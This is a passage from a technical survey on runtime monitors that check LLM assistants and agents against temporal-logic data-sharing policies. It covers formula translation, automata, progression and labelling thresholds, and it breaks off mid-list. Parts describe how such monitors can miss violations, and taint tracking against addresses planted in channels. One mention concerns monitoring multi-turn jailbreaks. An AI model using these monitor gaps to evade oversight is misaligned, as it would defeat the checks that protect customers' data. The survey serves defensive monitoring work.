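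On these figures, about one in three formulas that passed every check was correct. Quansah and Bonnah estimate that the checks caught 28.4% of wrong formulas. Their pass rate implies a lower figure, about 19%, because 72% of outputs were wrong and only 14% failed a check. The guarantee covers the conversion from restricted English to LTL and the absence of contradictions and empty rules, but not whether the network interpreted the requirement correctly.

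They examined 100 of the wrong formulas that had passed. In 41% of them, an operator was applied to the wrong part of the sentence, and 28% used the wrong temporal operator, such as weak until in place of until. The first error can be serious, even in the simplest consent rule. The correct formula is (¬s) W c. Misplacing the bracket gives ¬(s W c), which passes the checks because some traces satisfy it and others break it. But if the customer opens with a question about an invoice, the first step alone satisfies this formula, and the assistant may then share anything. If the customer opens by giving consent, the monitor reports a violation.

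### Comparing several translations

Comparing several candidate formulas for the same policy can sometimes reveal that one has the wrong meaning, which checking a single formula cannot do. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) obtains four candidates by running two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at low and high randomness. It then compiles every candidate into a DFA and finds where the automata differ. For example, if one candidate expresses "consent once" and another "consent in force", the trace {c}, {w}, {s} satisfies the first and violates the second.

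The system then asks a panel of language model judges whether each such trace fits the English rule. Judging one short trace is easier than writing a whole formula. The system uses the judges' decisions to have the candidate formulas revised, and repeats this until the candidates are equivalent or a stable one is close to another.

Before testing this method, Saha and colleagues examined the benchmarks that earlier work had used. In one, 76 of the 100 test pairs also appeared in the training data. Others contained ambiguous instructions such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", which leaves open whether the robot may pass through AP2 before it reaches AP1. The reference answers consistently allowed this. Saha and colleagues removed faulty pairs from all four benchmarks, and made stricter versions of two by also removing pairs whose timing was ambiguous.

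The table gives the percentage of formulas equivalent to the reference. AdaRule is an earlier method that learns guidelines for translation from training examples.

| Test set | One model with five examples | AdaRule | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL, robot instructions | 86.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| SynthNL, synthetic sentences | 76.5 | 78.9 | 75.8 |
| SpecNL | 87.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| LangNL | 89.7 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
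| ConfoNL without ambiguous timing | 93.4 | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| SynthNL without ambiguous timing | 97.4 | 81.6 | 100.0 |

Comparing automata improved on ordinary prompting by 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points on five of the six sets and did slightly worse on the other. Removing the ambiguous sentences from SynthNL made a much larger difference, raising the score for ordinary prompting from 76.5% to 97.4%. Most of the apparent errors on that set were therefore disagreements about what the English meant, which a better translator could not have resolved.

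These scores are much higher than Quansah and Bonnah's, but the tasks are easier. The robot instructions average nine words. Saha and colleagues also tried 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. The four initial candidates were equivalent for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the legal sections. A company's data policy is probably more like the legal sections than like the robot instructions.

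No reference formulas exist for these sections, so human reviewers judged whether one of the shortest traces that broke each final formula also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 sections (84%). This test can expose a formula that forbids something lawful, but it is weak at detecting one that forbids too little. All three readings of the consent rule would pass, because a single share with no earlier consent breaches each of them.

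A formula can be weaker than the rule it encodes, as in one example that Saha and colleagues present as a success. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit, and to stay there until it has passed. The formula expresses "as quickly as" with "eventually", so a driver who ignores an ambulance and stops on the shoulder an hour later still satisfies it.

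The method guarantees that a final formula is valid and uses only the propositions supplied, but not that it is faithful to the policy. If all four candidates contain the same mistake, no trace separates them and the process stops. Saha and colleagues accepted this risk because, in their tests, the models were right together much more often than they were wrong together. They found that the main obstacle in the driving law was missing propositions. For instance, one section lists several forms of aggressive driving, but the formula reduced them to a single proposition, "the driver is driving aggressively", so whatever labels the steps has to recognise those forms itself.

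### A guaranteed success rate

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee about faithfulness. It relies on *conformal prediction*, which uses cases with known answers to decide how many candidate answers to keep so that the right one is among them with a chosen probability.

The system builds a formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it repeatedly asks a language model the same question and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. Conformal prediction then selects a set of plausible answers. If the set contains one answer, the system adds it to the formula. If it contains several, a second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the answers in both sets. If several still remain, the user chooses, and if none remains, the translation stops.

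The guarantee is P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α, where ξ is the instruction, φ is the formula, ≡ means the two have the same meaning, and α is the error rate the user accepts. In one setting, Sundarsingh and colleagues report 99% success on new robot tasks with a user-intervention rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, consulting the second model before the user reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The tasks are short commands, such as picking up a red box and placing it in storage. Saha and colleagues' ConfoNL set, which derives from this work, has 98 such commands after cleaning.

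The probability applies to tasks drawn at random from the same source as the calibration examples, not to any particular formula. If a company has 20 policies, and each independently has a 99% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 82%. The company is also unlikely to have many similar policies with known formulas to calibrate on. Sundarsingh and colleagues report good results when new tasks differ from the calibration examples, but the guarantee does not hold in that case. The method also relies on the user to pick the right operator when the models cannot, and Greenman and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that users will.

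A formula can also come with a guarantee that it respects existing formal rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, check that every trace satisfying a new formula also satisfies each given safety rule, and return any counterexample to the language model for correction. They report no violations on their benchmarks. But a formula can pass this check without expressing the task the user described. For example, "never share anything" would pass against all three consent rules, whatever the task. The check also depends on the safety rules being right.

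For a company, the most useful safeguard may be to show whoever wrote the policy concrete histories instead of formulas. Someone who has never seen LTL can look at the five-step conversation above and say whether the second and third shares should be allowed, and those two answers determine which of the three readings is intended. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLMon, that does this by producing several interpretations of a rule and traces that distinguish them.

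### Rules that a finite automaton cannot express

Some policies are unambiguous but cannot be written in LTLf. A finite automaton cannot check a rule that needs unlimited memory or depends on information missing from the valuations.

The simplest rules that a finite automaton cannot enforce are those that require unlimited counting. Suppose an assistant may never issue more refunds than a manager has approved. An automaton with *n* states must be in the same state after *j* approvals as after *k*, for some *j* < *k* ≤ *n*, because there are *n* + 1 possible counts from 0 to *n*. If *k* refunds follow, the automaton gives the same verdict in both cases, although the refunds are permitted after *k* approvals and forbidden after *j*. An automaton can enforce a fixed limit, such as at most three refunds per session.

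Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, replace propositions with formulas about data, such as "the number of refunds is at most the number of approvals". Their logic can also compare a variable's values at different steps, so it can require a count to rise by one with each refund. But satisfiability becomes only semi-decidable. Their procedure will find a trace that satisfies a formula if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023), in *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, identify a condition called finite memory under which an improved procedure always stops.

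A monitor that reports "violated" as soon as no continuation can satisfy the rule has to solve, while it runs, the same hard problem as the consistency check before deployment. If the formula refers only to the past, checking the present step is still simple, because the monitor only has to update its counts and compare them.

Many systems can therefore keep the count outside the automaton. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this for agents that use tools. Ordinary code keeps the counters and gives the automaton facts such as "the refund tool has run at most three times". The formula stays in LTLf and the automaton stays finite, but the monitor as a whole no longer has a fixed number of states. However, a consistency check that treats these facts as unrelated propositions may consider impossible traces in which the number of calls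 falls.

Rules that require matching identities have a similar problem. A bank might allow transfers only to an account the assistant has verified. With the propositions "the assistant verifies an account" and "the assistant makes a transfer", the automaton cannot check whether both steps involved the same account. Defining a separate proposition for each account works only if the list of accounts is fixed in advance. First-order LTL adds variables, so the rule can be written as **G ∀x (t(x) → O v(x))**, where t(x) means a transfer to account x, v(x) means verification of x, and O means "now or at some earlier step".

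The monitor must then store every verified account, so its memory use grows with the number of accounts. Satisfiability is also undecidable for first-order LTL in general. Xiao and colleagues again avoid the richer logic. Their code stores a value, such as a caller's identity, compares it with a field in the current call, and passes the yes-or-no result to the automaton. A single stored value is enough if only the latest verified account matters, but the code needs the whole list if any previously verified account will do.

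LTL also measures time in steps rather than hours or days, so "within 30 days" has no fixed translation when steps arrive irregularly. *Metric temporal logic* attaches a time interval to an operator. With time measured in days, the rule that a company must grant a request for access to data within 30 days is **G(r → F[0,30] g)**, where *r* is the request and *g* is the grant. *Early Verification of Legal Compliance via Bounded Satisfiability Checking* (2022) uses a version that adds variables, which can link access to a data item at time 361 with the collection of the same item at time 0.

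Tracking events over a time window mainly takes memory. *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2018) describes a monitor that records every event within the relevant window. The record has a fixed maximum size only if the number of events per unit of time is limited. At 1,000 events a day, a 30-day window could require 30,000 entries. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors for past-time operators with time limits, which store time intervals in sets that vary in size as the trace proceeds.

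Some rules can need much less memory. For the access rule, if one grant answers all outstanding requests, the monitor needs to store only the time of the oldest unanswered request. It also needs a clock that creates a step when the deadline passes, because a monitor that runs only when a message arrives won't detect the breach until the next message.

The last limitation arises when several agents work at once without a shared order of events. Suppose one agent reads customers' messages and another shares customers' data. A customer withdraws consent at 10:00, the second agent shares that customer's data at 10:01, and the first agent's notice of the withdrawal reaches the second agent at 10:02. A central log shows the withdrawal before the share, but the second agent could not have known about it when it shared the data.

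*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) defines past-time rules over only the events that are *causally visible* to the agent making a decision, meaning events that could have influenced that agent, for instance through a chain of messages. A rule can refer to the latest visible event at another agent and to selected data stored there. Each agent evaluates its own rules as it runs, and Bollig proves that the result always matches the logic's definition. To evaluate the rules, the monitor keeps a *knowledge vector*, a record of the latest information about the other agents, so its memory use grows with the number of agents.

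In the example, the rule "the latest visible consent has not been withdrawn" is true at 10:01, so the agent shares the data. The monitor has evaluated the rule correctly, but the customer had already withdrawn consent. To prevent this, the company could make the second agent ask the first whether consent still stands before each share. That adds a delay and still misses a withdrawal that arrives after the reply.

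## Turning the formula into an automaton

The consent rule needs no counters, clocks or variables, so plain LTL can express it. Once the rule's author has chosen a formula, software can convert it into an automaton without further judgement about what the policy means. One method is *LTL progression*, which rewrites the formula after each step into the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the consent rule, the conversion is short enough to do by hand.

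### Deriving the consent automaton

*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives the rewriting rules. In the table, "φ after the step" is the result of applying these rules to φ with the valuation just read.

| Formula before the step | Formula after the step |
|---|---|
| a proposition *p* | true if the valuation contains *p*, otherwise false |
| ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ | the same connective, applied to its parts after the step |
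| X φ | φ |
| G φ | (φ after the step) ∧ G φ |
| F φ | (φ after the step) ∨ F φ |
| φ U ψ | (ψ after the step) ∨ ((φ after the step) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

Weak until follows the same rule as until, because the two differ only on traces where ψ never occurs, which can't be determined from a single step.

The forward-looking consent rule, (¬s W c) ∧ G(w → (¬s W c)), contains the same part twice. Let **B** stand for ¬s W c, a ban on sharing until the customer consents, and let **R** stand for G(w → B), which renews the ban at each withdrawal. The rule is then B ∧ R, and its two parts change as follows:

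- B becomes true if the valuation contains *c*, and false if it contains *s* without *c*. Otherwise it remains B.
- R remains R if the valuation lacks *w*. If *w* is present, R remains and whatever B becomes at that step joins it.

From B ∧ R, consent lifts the ban and leaves R. Sharing without consent gives false, and any other valuation gives B ∧ R again. From R, a withdrawal without consent gives B ∧ R, or false if the assistant also shares at that step. Any other valuation leaves R. Once the formula is false, it stays false.

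No other formulas arise, up to logical equivalence, so the automaton has three states:

- **N**, no consent in force: B ∧ R, the start state
- **Y**, consent in force: R
- **V**, violated: false

(N is the name of a state here, not the weak-next operator.) N and Y are accepting. If the trace ends in either state, what remains consists of "always" and "weak until", which an empty remainder satisfies. The full transition table is:

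| Valuation | From N | From Y | From V |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | N | Y | V |
| {c} | Y | Y | V |
| {w} | N | N | V |
| {s} | V | Y | V |
| {c, w} | Y | Y | V |
| {c, s} | Y | Y | V |
| {w, s} | V | V | V |
| {c, w, s} | Y | Y | V |

On the five-step conversation {c}, {}, {w}, {}, {s}, the automaton moves like this:

**N → Y → Y → N → N → V**

The share at step 5 finds the automaton in N and sends it to V.

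The policy's author has to decide whether consent or withdrawal prevails when both fall in the same step, as in the rows for {c, w} and {c, w, s}. In this automaton the consent prevails, even if the assistant shares at that step. Replacing *c* with c ∧ ¬w throughout the formula makes the withdrawal prevail, which matches the "inclusive since" described earlier. The automaton keeps its three states, and only four entries change. From both N and Y, {c, w} then leads to N and {c, w, s} leads to V.

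In the row for {c, s}, the automaton allows a share in the same step as the first consent. This is right if the step consists of a customer's message followed by the assistant's reply. If a step could contain a share followed by a consent, the automaton would accept a breach.

The automaton can't leave V, so it has to restart after each violation to catch later ones, as the monitor does in the audits of agents' logs. A restart loses information under the rule about loading a package at most once, but not under the consent rule, because the automaton enters V only when no consent is in force, and N is then the correct state.

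### How large the automaton can get

The same procedure works for any formula. Software applies every valuation to the starting formula, then to each new formula that results, until no new formulas appear. The process must stop because progression only combines a fixed set of temporal parts from the original formula, using "and", "or" and "not".

With *n* building blocks, there are 2^(2ⁿ) combinations that differ in meaning. The consent rule has two blocks, B and R, so 16 combinations are possible, but only three arise. Five blocks allow more than four billion. This worst case is *doubly exponential*, and some formulas reach that rate of growth. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, credit Kupferman and Vardi with the proof that no construction can avoid it.

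Rules that people write by hand seldom come near this limit. Bauer and colleagues built monitors from formulas that Dwyer and others had drawn from a survey of real specifications, with patterns such as "P must always be preceded by Q". Almost all the monitors for the LTL formulas had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. The tree-shaped rule from the experiments with judges has 679 states, which is unusually large for a monitoring rule, but a computer can still handle its table easily.

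Harder formulas come from *synthesis*, the task of writing a program that is guaranteed to satisfy a specification. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used 1,145 benchmark formulas from a synthesis competition, and building the automaton exceeded the 300-second limit for 30 of them, or 2.6%. Policies that fit in a sentence or two should mostly be easier, although a long legal section could produce a formula that hard.

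A *nondeterministic* automaton, which can have several possible next states, is at most exponentially large, so stopping there avoids the second exponential. In practice, though, it is often larger than the deterministic automaton. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) cites experiments in which the smallest deterministic automata tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones that existing tools built. Deterministic automata have a standard procedure for merging states that behave alike, which removes most of their states.

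### Conditions in place of valuations

The table above lists all eight valuations, and each extra proposition doubles that number. Li and colleagues use 15 propositions to describe a dialogue, so a full table would need 32,768 entries per state, even though their automata have only two or three states.

Labeling each transition with a *guard*, a Boolean condition that can cover several valuations at once, shortens the table. From N, the guard c leads to Y, s ∧ ¬c leads to V and ¬s ∧ ¬c leads back to N. From Y, the guard w ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬s leads to N, w ∧ ¬c ∧ s leads to V and c ∨ ¬w leads back to Y. V needs only the guard "true". These seven guards replace 24 table entries. Each valuation must satisfy exactly one of a state's guards, or the automaton would no longer be deterministic.

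Software often stores the guards of a state as a *decision diagram*, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in the next state. In state N, the diagram tests *c* first. If *c* is true, the next state is Y. If not, the diagram tests *s* and ends in V or N. It does not test *w*, because a withdrawal changes nothing when no consent is in force.

Spot, the library that Quansah and Bonnah used for their checks, combines decision diagrams with progression. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes how Spot's synthesis tool gives each formula one diagram whose end points are the possible successor formulas, so the tool never has to go through the valuations one by one. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) reports that such diagrams have also made Spot's general LTL translator faster on a large class of formulas, even when it converts the result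 into an ordinary list of transitions.

With MONA, software instead first rewrites the LTLf formula in first-order or second-order logic, as explicit statements about positions in the trace, and MONA then builds the automaton. Its limit is usually memory. In *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019), formulas that MONA had not finished after 1,000 seconds generally still failed when given more time, because the decision diagrams had grown too large. Lydia, which extends a method by De Giacomo and Favorito, builds automata for the parts of a formula and then combines them.

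Comparisons between these tools go out of date quickly. In 2017, *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* found that Spot could not handle conjunctions of more than four randomly chosen conditions, while MONA handled longer ones. In 2026, *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* used Spot as the state of the art.

### Several rules at once

A company with many rules can run one automaton for each, or combine them into a *product* whose states track the status of every rule. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) notes that combining two existing automata takes time polynomial in their sizes, but combining many can make the product very large. With separate consents for 20 kinds of data, the product must track which of the 20 are in force, so even after merging all the violated states it has 2²⁰ + 1 states, more than a million. Running 20 separate automata instead takes 20 small lookups per step and shows which rule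 the assistant broke.

Separate automata can, however, miss a conflict between rules. For example, a shop might have two policies. After a customer withdraws consent, the assistant must never share their data again (**G(w → G ¬s)**). Every order must eventually lead to sharing the delivery address with a courier (**G(o → F s)**, where *o* means "the customer places an order"). If a customer orders and then withdraws consent before the assistant shares the address, no continuation can satisfy both policies. Each separate automaton stays undecided because its own rule can still be satisfied. The product automaton can report the violation at the withdrawal, when a person could still cancel the order.

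### Accepted so far and settled for good

After each step, the state of a DFA built from an LTLf formula shows whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended there. But a monitor usually has to determine whether later events could still change that result. Whether the trace currently satisfies or violates the rule, the result may be final or may still change.

| | The trace obeys the rule so far | The trace breaks the rule so far |
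|---|---|---|
| Later steps could change this | consent rule, in N or Y | complaint rule, with a complaint outstanding |
| Nothing can change this | "consent once", after the first consent | consent rule, in V |

Under the "consent once" reading, ¬s W c, progression turns the formula into "true" when the customer first consents. Nothing that happens later can violate the rule, so the monitor can report "satisfied" and stop, which it can never do under the "consent in force" reading.

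The DFA's current state determines the monitor's verdict. The verdict is "violated" if no accepting state is reachable from the current state, "satisfied" if every reachable state, including the current one, is accepting, and "undecided" otherwise. Software can compute the verdict for each state once, before the monitor starts.

Bauer and colleagues construct a three-valued monitor for traces that could continue forever. They build one automaton for the formula and another for its negation, and in each they mark the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite continuation. The verdict is "violated" when the formula's automaton can no longer be in a marked state, because no continuation can then satisfy the formula. It is "satisfied" when the same happens in the negation's automaton, because every continuation then satisfies the formula. They then make both automata deterministic,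 combine them into a product and merge equivalent states. The software package *LTL3 Tools* generates such monitors.

Their worked example is a rule that no thread in a C++ program may start before the program has finished initialising, and that initialisation must eventually finish. The product has four states and the final monitor has three, one for each verdict. An alarm based on a two-valued DFA would sound during normal startup, because a trace ending there would not satisfy the formula.

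No unfinished trace determines whether the complaint rule is satisfied or violated, so this construction gives a monitor with a single state for that rule. A company that audits finished sessions therefore needs LTLf acceptance, and one that wants to intervene during a session needs the three-valued verdict.

### Three ways to run the monitor

The automaton need not be built in full before the assistant starts work. Alamdari and colleagues apply progression as the trace unfolds and keep only the current formula. On the five-step conversation, their monitor would hold B ∧ R, then R, then B ∧ R again, and finally false. It adds an entry to its evidence log only when the formula changes, so the log would contain the consent (step 1), the withdrawal (step 3) and the share (step 5), but not the questions about invoices and opening hours.

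They prefer progression to a compiled automaton for several reasons. Progression keeps each rule recognisable, so the monitor can identify which one the system broke. Engineers can add or remove a rule without compiling anything. People can also read the remaining formula, and the system can insert it into a language model's prompt to remind the model what it still has to do or avoid.

These advantages are smaller than they seem. With separate automata, engineers can also tell which rule was broken and add or remove others, and a compiler can label each state with its formula, as in the derivation of N, Y and V. Progression has a stronger advantage for large formulas, because it constructs only the formulas that the trace reaches, even if the full automaton would have billions of states.

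Progression can also divide a rule among several monitors, as in Bauer and Falcone's method. When one component of a system cannot observe a proposition, its monitor sends the unresolved part of the formula to another component's monitor. The method assumes that all components share a clock, which Bollig's communicating agents lack.

One weakness of progression is that the formula can grow with the trace unless the software simplifies it. Without simplification, the formula for the consent rule would hold a hundred copies of B after a hundred withdrawals in a row. Bauer and Falcone report that a few simplification rules usually prevent this.

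The other weakness is that progression can be too late in detecting that a formula can no longer be satisfied. In the shop with the courier, the remaining formula after the order and the withdrawal contains G ¬s ∧ F s, "never share and eventually share". No trace can satisfy this, but the rewriting rules don't turn it into "false", so the monitor stays undecided until the assistant shares, and forever if it never does. Bauer and Falcone's theorem of 2011 equates every result other than true or false with "undecided", which holds only if the software also detects contradictions of this kind. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and cite a later version of Bauer and Falcone's work for the view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That may be true of single rules, but it is less convincing for a policy that several departments have written. A satisfiability check after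 each step would close the gap, but it can take time exponential in the size of the formula.

For past-time rules, Havelund and Roşu found a method that needs neither an automaton nor rewriting. Whether a "since" formula is true now depends only on the present valuation and on whether the formula was true one step ago. For the consent rule:

**in force now = c ∨ (¬w ∧ in force one step ago)**

The monitor raises an alarm if *s* is true and "in force now" is false. On the five-step conversation, the stored value goes true, true, false, false, false, and the share at step 5 raises the alarm. The stored bit takes the place of N and Y. The method has no counterpart to V, because it evaluates the condition again at every step and can report every breach without a restart.

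Their general algorithm numbers the parts of a formula and generates a program that computes each part after the smaller parts it depends on. The program stores two bits for each part, its present and previous values. The formula s → (¬w S c) has six parts, counting itself, so it takes 12 bits, though only the bit for "since" has to be kept from one step to the next.

The savings are larger for rules that look further back. One such rule is that each share must follow an authorisation given exactly ten steps earlier. A DFA for this rule needs at least 1,024 states, because it has to distinguish every pattern of authorisations over the last ten steps. The past-time program has 13 parts and needs 26 bits.

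The first step needs special handling because no step precedes it. Havelund and Roşu assume that whatever holds at the first step had always held before it. Under this assumption, an assistant that receives an authorisation and shares at the first step would satisfy the ten-step rule, which the company presumably didn't intend. The consent rule has a similar problem if the monitor starts partway through a conversation, because the monitor would begin in N even if the customer had already consented.

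Roşu and Havelund's *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* also describes a step-by-step method for future-time formulas. Whether an "eventually" formula is true at a given step depends on the next step rather than the previous one, so the method has to run from the end of the trace to the beginning. It works for auditing a finished log, but it cannot stop a share in progress.

| | Compiled DFA | Progression | Past-time program |
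|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the start | doubly exponential at worst | none | proportional to the formula's length |
| Time per step | one table lookup, or at most one test per proposition | proportional to the current formula, which may grow | proportional to the formula's length |
| Memory during the run | the table and the current state | the current formula | two bits per part of the formula |
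| Rules it can handle | any LTLf formula | any LTL formula | "always" followed by a condition on the past |
| When it reports a violation | as early as possible, with three-valued labels | sometimes later | at the step where the condition fails |

The compiled DFA is the natural choice for a company with a fixed set of short rules, because all customers can share one table. A million copies of the consent monitor then need only two bits each for their current states, or 250 kilobytes altogether. For larger formulas, Bauer and colleagues also implemented a monitor that stores nondeterministic automata and tracks the set of states they could be in. This avoids the second exponential growth in memory but makes each step slower.

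### What the proof covers

The construction is correct because of a property of progression that Bauer and Falcone state as a lemma. A trace that begins with valuation σ satisfies φ exactly when the rest of the trace satisfies the formula obtained by progressing φ through σ. Applying the lemma at each step shows that, after any number of valuations, the whole trace obeys the consent rule exactly when the remainder satisfies the current state's formula. In state V that formula is "false", so no continuation can make the trace satisfy the rule. From N and Y, some continuations keep the rule and others break it, so "undecided" is the correct verdict in both states.

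Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitor outputs the correct three-valued verdict for every LTL formula and every finite sequence of valuations, however long or unlikely the sequence is. For LTLf, the corresponding guarantee is that the DFA is equivalent to the formula.

Even when a construction has been proven correct, the software that carries it out can have bugs, but such bugs are relatively easy to find in automata. A person can check the 24 entries for the consent rule by hand. For larger rules, an engineer can compile the same formula with two unrelated tools, such as Spot and MONA, and compare the results. Both tools produce the smallest DFA for the formula, which is unique apart from the names of its states, so any other difference means that at least one result is wrong.

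The proof takes the valuations as given. If the grounding layer misses the withdrawal at step 3, the automaton receives {c}, {}, {}, {}, {s} and permits the share, which is the correct verdict for that sequence.

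## Labelling what happened at each step

The withdrawal at step 3 affects the automaton only if the grounding layer detects it. Alamdari and colleagues define this layer as a function that takes the history of inputs and outputs and returns the propositions that are true at the latest step. In the simplest case, the function needs only the last exchange. Designers can build this function in several ways.

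| Labeller | What it reads | What it returns | How to add a proposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | the name and fields of a tool call | an exact yes or no | write a few lines of code |
| Text matchers | words and patterns in a message | yes or no | write new patterns |
| One trained classifier per proposition | text, an image or sensor readings | a probability | collect labelled examples and train |
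| One prompted language model | text or an image, with a definition of each proposition | usually yes or no | write a definition |

A monitor can mix these, as the consent monitor does with code for *s* and a classifier or language model for *c* and *w*.

### Facts that code can read exactly

Even a tool call takes some preparation to label. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a checker for agents that write a whole plan of tool calls as a short program before they act. The program may pass a recipient and a message to a tool by position or by name, so two calls that do the same thing can look different. The checker uses the tool's definition to convert both into one form, so they produce the same propositions.

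The checker also labels where each value came from, which is often more useful than the value itself. Suppose a program reads the messages in a channel, has a language model extract Bob's email address from them, and emails that address. Anyone who can post in the channel could have planted a false address, so the checker marks it as *tainted*. A value computed from several sources gets the label of the least trusted one. A rule against sending messages to tainted recipients then blocks the plan without judging whether the address looks suspicious.

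The weakness of this method is *over-tainting*. The description of a calendar event is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the checker runs before the program, when the event's author is still unknown. It therefore marks the description as tainted, which can block a harmless plan. *CaMeLoT* compares the checker with CaMeL, the system it extends, which checks each call as the program runs. Of 97 tasks, seven succeeded with CaMeL but not with the new checker. Six of those were office tasks, the group in which the new checker could fully reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for only one of 14 functions. Over-tainting is a likely cause of these failures, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

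Exact labels also don't help if the formula omits a relevant fact. One of Xiao and colleagues' rules requires an agent that has read untrusted content to ask for reconfirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula is equivalent to ¬*send* W *confirm*, which has no proposition for the reading. Unless the system restarts the rule at each such reading, one early confirmation permits every later send. This is the same "consent once" mistake, and it occurs even though code can determine both propositions exactly.

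For the consent rule, *s* is exact only if every share goes through the sharing tool. An assistant that can also write emails could put the customer's address in the body of one, and recognising that requires interpreting the text.

### One classifier per fact, or one model for all

A company could train a separate classifier for withdrawals. It would take little compute to run, and engineers could test or replace it without changing the classifier that labels consents. However, training examples may be hard to find. If one message in 500 withdraws consent, a person has to read about 10,000 messages to collect 20 withdrawals.

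A prompted language model needs only a definition of each proposition, such as "the customer tells the company to stop sharing their data", and it can label them all in one call. As the audits of agents' logs showed, even small models can do this accurately when the text of a step contains the answer. But one misreading may corrupt several labels. The labels can also change when the provider updates the model, or from one run to the next if the model samples its answers at random. The monitor should therefore store the labels it used, because labelling the transcript again may not reproduce them.

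Some propositions follow from others by rules that no general model would know. A bank's terms might say that closing an account ends all consents attached to it, so "please close my account" should set *w*. *RvLLM* (2025) presents a system in which experts write such domain knowledge formally. The system checks a language model's output by *forward chaining*, which means applying if-then rules to known facts until nothing new follows. Its rules are not temporal, and *RvLLM* lists the rule language's limited expressiveness as a weakness, but simple rules may be enough for a labeller.

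### From a probability to a label

The classifier returns a probability, but the automaton accepts only yes or no, so the designer has to choose a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is rarely right, because missing an event and reporting one that didn't happen are seldom equally harmful.

Let *p* be the probability that a message withdraws consent, *M* the cost of missing a withdrawal and *F* the cost of reporting a false one. Reporting a withdrawal costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and not reporting one costs *pM*. The labeller should therefore set *w* whenever

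***p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)**

Falsely detecting a withdrawal only means that the assistant has to ask again, while missing one can lead to unlawful sharing. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold for *w* is 1/21, or about 0.05. For *c*, the dangerous mistake is detecting a consent that the customer never gave. With the same ratio, its threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. An unclear message is therefore more easily labelled a withdrawal than a consent.

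The calculation works only if the classifier is *calibrated*, meaning that about 5% of the messages it scores at 0.05 are withdrawals. If the true share at that score is 20%, the threshold is far too high. Engineers can check calibration by grouping labelled messages by score and counting the withdrawals in each group, which again takes many examples of a rare event.

Another approach is to choose the threshold from labelled examples. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, which lets the user set a limit on false alarms and finds thresholds that catch as many unsafe outputs as possible within that limit. A company with the consent rule would probably want to limit missed withdrawals instead. The result also depends on who labelled the examples. In CRC Monitor's experiment on mathematical reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each solution was correct, so the limit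 on false alarms holds relative to o3-mini's judgements, even where those are wrong.

### Context without hindsight

A message often makes sense only in context. "Yes, go ahead" is consent to data sharing if the assistant has just asked for it, but not if the assistant has just offered to resend an invoice. The labeller therefore needs the assistant's previous message as input. It should still label only the current event, and the automaton should track whether consent remains in force.

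How much history to give the model is a practical choice. The previous question is enough to interpret "yes", but "stop doing what we agreed in March" may refer to an agreement made hundreds of messages earlier. Supplying the whole conversation would cover both, but it would take more computation per step and include more irrelevant text that could cause labelling errors.

A label at step *t* may use only what the monitor has seen by step *t*, not later messages, and it must not change afterwards. Suppose a customer writes "actually, forget it" at step 3, and the labeller takes this to be about an invoice. The assistant shares the customer's data at step 4. At step 5 the customer explains that they meant the data sharing. The monitor may set *w* at step 5, but may not add it to step 3.

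The label stays fixed even though the correction is probably right, because the assistant had to act at step 4 on what was known then. If labels could change, an audit might find breaches that no live monitor could have stopped, or erase an alarm that had already blocked a reply. Li and colleagues therefore require that if two dialogues are identical up to turn *t*, their valuations up to turn *t* are identical too. They apply the same idea within a turn, so labels for the user's message depend only on the text up to that message, while labels for the reply may also use the reply.

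An auditor who wants to know what the customer really meant can label the finished transcript with hindsight. This produces a second trace, which serves a different purpose and shouldn't overwrite the first.

### Facts and verdicts

Suppose a designer replaces *c*, *w* and *s* with a single proposition *v*, "the assistant shares data without valid consent". The rule becomes G ¬*v*, and its automaton has two states, moving to "violated" the first time the classifier labels *v* true. The proofs about automata still hold, but the automaton now only records whether the classifier has detected a violation. The classifier has to track consent and withdrawal and determine whether consent was valid when the data was shared, with no proof that it does so correctly.

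The same temptation is stronger in monitors for harmful content, where "the assistant gives a harmful answer" seems a natural proposition. Li and colleagues avoid it in SpecGuard, their monitor for multi-turn jailbreaks. They admit a proposition only if it meets four conditions:

- the labeller can determine it from the dialogue so far;
- it describes an observation and not a verdict;
- it separates at least one pair of similar dialogues that differ in safety;
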